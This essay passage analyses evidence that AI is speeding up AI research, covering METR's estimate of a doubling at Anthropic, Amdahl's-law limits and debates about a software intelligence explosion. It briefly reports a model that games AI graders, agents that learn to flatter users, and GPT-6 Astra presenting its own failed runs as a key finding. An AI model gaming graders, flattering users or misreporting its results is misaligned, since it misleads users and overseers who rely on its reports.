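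Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of each. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as much research, which would require only twice as much code. Since the amount of code actually rose eightfold, code must partly substitute for other work. For example, a researcher might test ten variants instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Under standard economic models of such substitution, Kwa finds a gain of more than twofold in every case.

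This holds only if a line of code in 2026 is as useful and as concise as one from before 2025, an assumption Kwa states. One reader of Kwa's post objected that a company may test more product ideas because testing is easier, and find good ones about as often as before. Other researchers at METR also disagree with the conclusion. Unless most of the extra code is worthless, the argument does rule out the view that coding was never a bottleneck and the extra code has changed nothing.

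### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures results instead of activity. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and saw scores for unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

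Anthropic's staff estimated much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

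Even if the answers were accurate, they would not contradict a doubling. By Amdahl's law, a company that does 55% of its work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed works only twice as fast overall. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. Training runs also take time, however quickly someone sets them up.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the measured figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

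METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but this figure is a judgment with wide uncertainty, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. No experiment can settle the question, because there is no equivalent company working without agents to compare Anthropic with. METR also heard that AI mostly helps researchers at Anthropic and rarely makes full contributions on its own.

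OpenAI's own index shows a smaller change. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points that Epoch AI measured for the leading models since late 2024. But the two indexes combine different benchmarks, and neither figure compares OpenAI with its own past, so the ratio does not show that OpenAI has gained less from agents than Anthropic.

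Forecasters have taken evidence of this kind seriously. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research.

### Figures that the companies choose

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this drawback. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster.

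The two companies have reasons to prefer sometimes high figures and sometimes low ones. OpenAI repeats its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about why customers will spend more on AI, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. But Anthropic also has a reason to prefer low figures, because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra believes the company has already crossed that threshold.

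In its public risk report from August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

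A company's choice of which figures to publish can mislead readers even when every figure is correct. Tracking 20 measures and publishing the three that rose fastest is like running 20 trials and reporting only the best. Anthropic's training-code test is less prone to this problem because the company repeats it with every release, so readers can compare one model with the next. Companies don't yet share definitions for counts such as agent-workdays and AI-led tasks, so a higher number at one company may reflect only a different way of counting.

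Outside reviewers with access to non-public material can catch faults that readers of a public summary would miss. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May using such material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also judged the survey too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

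## Whether an AI can be a good engineer and weaker elsewhere

Agents at OpenAI can now watch over most training runs without help, while staff keep most of the planning for themselves. An AI might therefore become a competent machine learning engineer well before it is competent at most other work. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning engineering gives fast, measurable feedback, because every trial ends in a score.
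2. AI improves soonest at work that gives such feedback.
3. The work requires few abilities beyond writing code, using statistics and reading results.
4. An AI can therefore become good at this work while it is still weaker at other work.

The second premise follows partly from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for good answers, so training is easiest where a program can tell good answers from bad ones. An agent can also use a program's scores while it works, by keeping the changes that raise them. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports Karpathy's advice that researchers take themselves out of the loop wherever objective metrics exist. He does not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

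The conclusion is only about the order in which AI systems gain abilities. If they gain the other abilities within a few months, the argument could be correct but matter little in practice.

### What each level of delegation requires

How few abilities the work needs depends on how much of it an engineer hands over.

| Ability | Choosing numbers in a fixed space | Engineering to a given metric | Changing how the model learns |
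|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of earlier trials | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Telling a real gain from luck | Useful | Essential | Essential |
| Writing and debugging code | Not needed | Essential | Essential |
| Knowing what the data mean | Not needed | Often essential | Sometimes needed |
| Knowing earlier research | Useful | Useful | Essential |
| Choosing problems and knowing when to give up | Not needed | Needed within the time limit | Essential |
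| Reporting results accurately | Not needed | Useful | Essential |

None of the three levels requires charm, a voice or control of a body. Someone has to install and repair the machines, but that is usually a different job. Getting a share of a company's computing power can take negotiation, which a person could do for the agent.

The first column covers a very narrow set of abilities. TPE tunes networks without using language, and in Centaur a language model with only 0.8 billion weights was enough to advise a classical optimizer.

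Even when the metric is given, an engineer needs knowledge beyond machine learning. Suppose a hospital wants to predict, when patients arrive, which of them will need intensive care. Its records include how long each patient stayed, which nobody knows on arrival. An agent that only maximizes the validation score will use that column, because the validation data contain it too. To leave it out, the agent has to know something about hospitals, and its next job may require knowledge of insurance claims or satellite images. The third premise is therefore right that the work needs few kinds of ability, but wrong if it means that knowledge of machine learning is enough.

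### Slow runs and scores that miss the purpose

Small training runs give an agent frequent feedback. At five minutes per trial, it can see 288 results a day. A team whose final training run takes three weeks could see about 17 results a year, and few companies could afford even that many. Engineers can choose learning rates on small models and transfer them to large ones, but small models don't reliably predict whether people will find a large one useful.

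Nathan Lambert, who works on training open language models, makes the related objection in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that a model can be more accurate on paper without making its users more productive, and that nobody knows whether further reductions in loss will be worth money. Lambert also estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the engineer must avoid making the model worse at other tasks. PostTrainBench leaves out much of this difficulty, because each agent prepares its model for a single test.

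GPT-6.2 Astra may be a recent example of the problem. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's reading of users' reactions, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

A defender of the argument can reply that human engineers also rely on rough measures and cannot train the final model several times to see what works. Slow feedback removes much of an agent's speed advantage, but it does not give people better information. Developers can also measure usefulness more directly, for instance by asking users which of two answers they prefer. An agent that optimizes for those votes may learn to flatter users, so a person still has to check whether the new measure reflects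 usefulness.

### Whether checkable work comes first

Results in mathematics, where a program can often check the answer, support the second premise. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for developers who build with AI.

Scores are much lower on work that a client has to judge. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and audio work, and measures how often human evaluators consider the result at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best rate of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, while the best agent on MLE-bench won medals in about 70% of its Kaggle competitions. The two benchmarks use different standards, so the size of the gap means little. The best freelance rate was only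 2.5% when the benchmark came out, so AI is improving quickly at some of this work too.

A fairer comparison uses the same employer and the same kind of grading for every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work and scored the results on the standards Epoch AI sets for its staff. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer made a simple chart.

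This test will tend to make AI look bad even as it improves, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to succeed on its first attempt most of the time, and now partly automates that step.

Besides feedback, investment may also help explain why AI systems became good at coding early. Companies have put more effort into coding because they can sell coding tools and use them for their own research. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, notes that code and video creation have been a focus of AI development. If investment explains much of the lead, other abilities could catch up once companies train for them.

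Simulated robot control may be an example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores on RoboDojo, a benchmark that uses a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, and its successor Fable 5.2, released about two months later, scored 64.9%. A simulator can score each attempt automatically, so this gain also fits the second premise. But it shows that physical control, which an engineer doesn't need, need not lag behind for long.

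### How strongly abilities go together

General ability explains much of the difference between AI models' benchmark scores, but not all of it, so a model could be good at engineering and weaker elsewhere. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between open language models on a set of standard benchmarks. Epoch AI (2025) describes a further factor, which it calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. Models with more of it were better at working as agents, and worse at mathematics and interpreting images, than their general level would suggest.

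High correlations in such studies do not mean that the leading models have similar strengths. Suppose that a model's score on any test is the sum of its general ability and a part specific to that test. If general ability has a standard deviation G across the models and the specific parts have a standard deviation P, the correlation between two tests is

G² / (G² + P²)

Suppose P is 5 points. Among models from several years, G might be 20 points, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Among the best current models, G might be only 2 points, and the correlation falls to 0.14. Coding ability would then be a very poor predictor of which of these leading models is better at anything else.

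Two models that led the field in September 2026 show this pattern. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* collected scores from independent testers and from tests that both companies ran under comparable conditions. The last row comes from Hindustan Times.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (broad mix of tasks) | 82.2 | 83.4 | −1.2 |
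| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9% | 55.8% | 2.1 |
| OSWorld 2 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 72.9% | −0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 64.6% | 52.6% | 12.0 |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 41.4% | 31.4% | 10.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 57.2% | 65.0% | −7.8 |
| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 29.8% | 27.6% | 2.2 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were almost level on the broad test and in coding, but each was well ahead in at least one other area. Small gaps may come from how a company ran the test. Hindustan Times, for example, gives GPT-6 Astra 68.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, 3.5 points more than in the table. The larger gaps are harder to explain this way. Fable 5.2 led by only 4.4 points on a coding benchmark, but its score in robot control was more than twice GPT-6 Astra's.

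Epoch AI found a similar gap in a November 2026 test that used tasks from its own work. Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The older GPT-6 Astra had also averaged 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model was no better at this work than its predecessor.

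These figures support the claim that an AI can be strong in one area and weaker in another, but the best engineering agents are broadly capable models with weak spots. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would need at most 20 minutes of his attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about public projects before bidding opened. It then read the agendas of 201 local governments to prepare the first issues. Mollick considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, with gaps inside many tasks.

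### Specialized tools and general agents

Engineering may not require the breadth that current agents have. In AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that many specialized tools can automate AI research without any single general agent. He gives the example of gradients, which researchers before modern deep learning worked out by hand for each new kind of model. Software such as Theano took over that job, which let far more people build neural networks. Search algorithms and experiment trackers removed other obstacles.

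Drexler says removing one bottleneck brings only a small improvement, but it would be a revolution to remove them all. The tools also need coordination, which Drexler treats as one more task that software can learn. On this view, a narrow tuning program is possible and useful, and the overall system can become general even if none of its parts is.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools that only answer questions will lose to agents that act. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time, so it learns faster. It is also worth more to a company, because nobody has to approve every step. Gwern lists tuning among the tasks where choosing actions improves the result.

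The evidence so far supports both writers in part. TPE, a pure tool, tied with an agent based on Opus 4.6, but it needed a person to set up its search space. An agent also does not need to be good at everything, so Gwern's argument supports building agents more than it supports giving them broad abilities. Breadth has a separate economic cause, since companies can sell one general model to many kinds of customers. They can also make a model uneven on purpose, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

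### Weakness inside the field

Some of the clearest weaknesses are within machine learning itself, which the argument contrasts with other work. GPT-6 Astra, which solves nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, failed to match a published training method even when it started from a partial version of that method. In a pilot experiment it ran for Epoch AI, it also set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

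After using more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, Latent Space's testers nevertheless call GPT-6 Astra one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Both judgments can be right, because the testers' tasks had a clear purpose, while the pilot experiment required the model to check whether its own result made sense. A proof checker rejects a false step at once, but a badly designed experiment can run without an error message and produce a believable number.

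Hong found related faults in newer models in the November tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An earlier model had failed in much the same way in shadow evaluations of open-ended research.

Similar faults appear in biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's own assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 has "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model reviewed literature and did computational analysis well, but it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. Poor research judgment therefore seems to be common across fields, and AI systems doing machine learning engineering avoid it only when someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success.

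Current models are good at well-specified engineering and weaker at directing research. Directing a research team requires both skills, so an AI that is competent at the first two levels of delegation may not be competent at the third.

### How much partial automation can save

An AI that does only part of the job well can still save a lot of time, but the rest of the job limits the gain. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, then

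speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law again, written as a speed-up.

| Share of the work, s | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18× | 1.37× | 1.43× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.67× | 3.57× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.90× | 6.90× | 20× |

If tuning and running experiments made up 30% of a project, removing them entirely would make the project at most 1.43 times as fast. Making 80% of the work ten times faster would make it about 3.6 times as fast. As the last column shows, once the agent is very fast (large k), only a larger s makes much difference.

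Checking an agent's output reduces the speed-up. Suppose an agent does 80% of a project ten times as fast, but people then spend a tenth of the project's original time checking its output. The speed-up falls from 3.57 to 1/(0.2 + 0.08 + 0.1), or 2.6. Hong and colleagues found that every task in their test would have needed revision or rejection, so the time spent checking is not negligible. Any step that an agent cannot shorten, such as a training run, also limits the speed-up. If training runs take up 40% of a project and last as long as before, no agent can make the project more than 2.5 times as fast.

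The formula can also understate the gain because it holds the mix of work fixed. Kwa argues that when code becomes easier to produce, it can partly replace other work.

### Whether faster engineering feeds on itself

These speed-ups assume that the AI itself doesn't improve. If the research produces a better AI, which then does a larger share of the next round of research, progress might keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this is plausible even if the amount of hardware stays the same, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought.

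Eth and Davidson estimate that improvements in AI software, which includes architectures, training methods and data, have been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every six months. They imagine AI systems that can replace any remote worker in AI research. A company that could train such a system would have enough computing power to run a great many copies, which together might do the work of millions of top researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that the halving time might then shrink to a month or two.

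Whether progress would continue to accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In a simple model where AI does all the research and twice the efficiency means twice the research per day, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long, so a first doubling of two months leads to one of 1.6 months and then 1.3. If r is 0.75, each takes 1.26 times as long, and the sequence is 2, 2.5 and 3.2 months. Eth and Davidson conclude from historical data that r is probably above 1. But they measured past research effort by the number of human researchers, while computing power was growing too. If more experiments caused part of the past progress, extra researchers with fixed hardware would achieve less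 than that estimate implies.

Eth and Davidson discuss this limit on experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. They reply that better algorithms have made both experiments and training more efficient, and could continue to do so. They concede that the first fully capable systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, though they expect that number to fall quickly.

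Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development but thinks losses along the way will keep progress closer to a straight line. He agrees that AI assistants will take over hyperparameters and other settings. But he recalls the excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says it never changed his job. Three kinds of friction make him doubt that agents will bring a runaway acceleration:

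- **Narrow goals.** Agents are good at improving one metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together.
- **Similar agents.** Thousands of copies tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher may find work for 30 or 40 agents a day, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks.
- **Limited resources.** Leaders still decide who gets computing power, and are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth to agents working alone.

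The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Eth and Davidson's main argument starts when AI can do all of the research, while Lambert describes agents that leave some of it to people. Under the formula, an AI that does 55% of the work can make research at most 2.2 times as fast, however fast it works. A fourfold speed-up requires the AI to do at least 75% of the work, and a tenfold one at least 90%. An AI engineer that is strong at tuning but weaker at choosing problems would therefore bring a large but limited gain until its judgment improved.

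In the latest evidence, METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this and changed its view of the obstacles several times. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

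A doubling fits both accounts, because a feedback loop and a one-time gain from better tools would look alike at first. A second doubling without a matching increase in computing power would be much harder for Lambert to explain, and would probably require AI to take over work that people at Anthropic still do. Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarizes METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could still increase.
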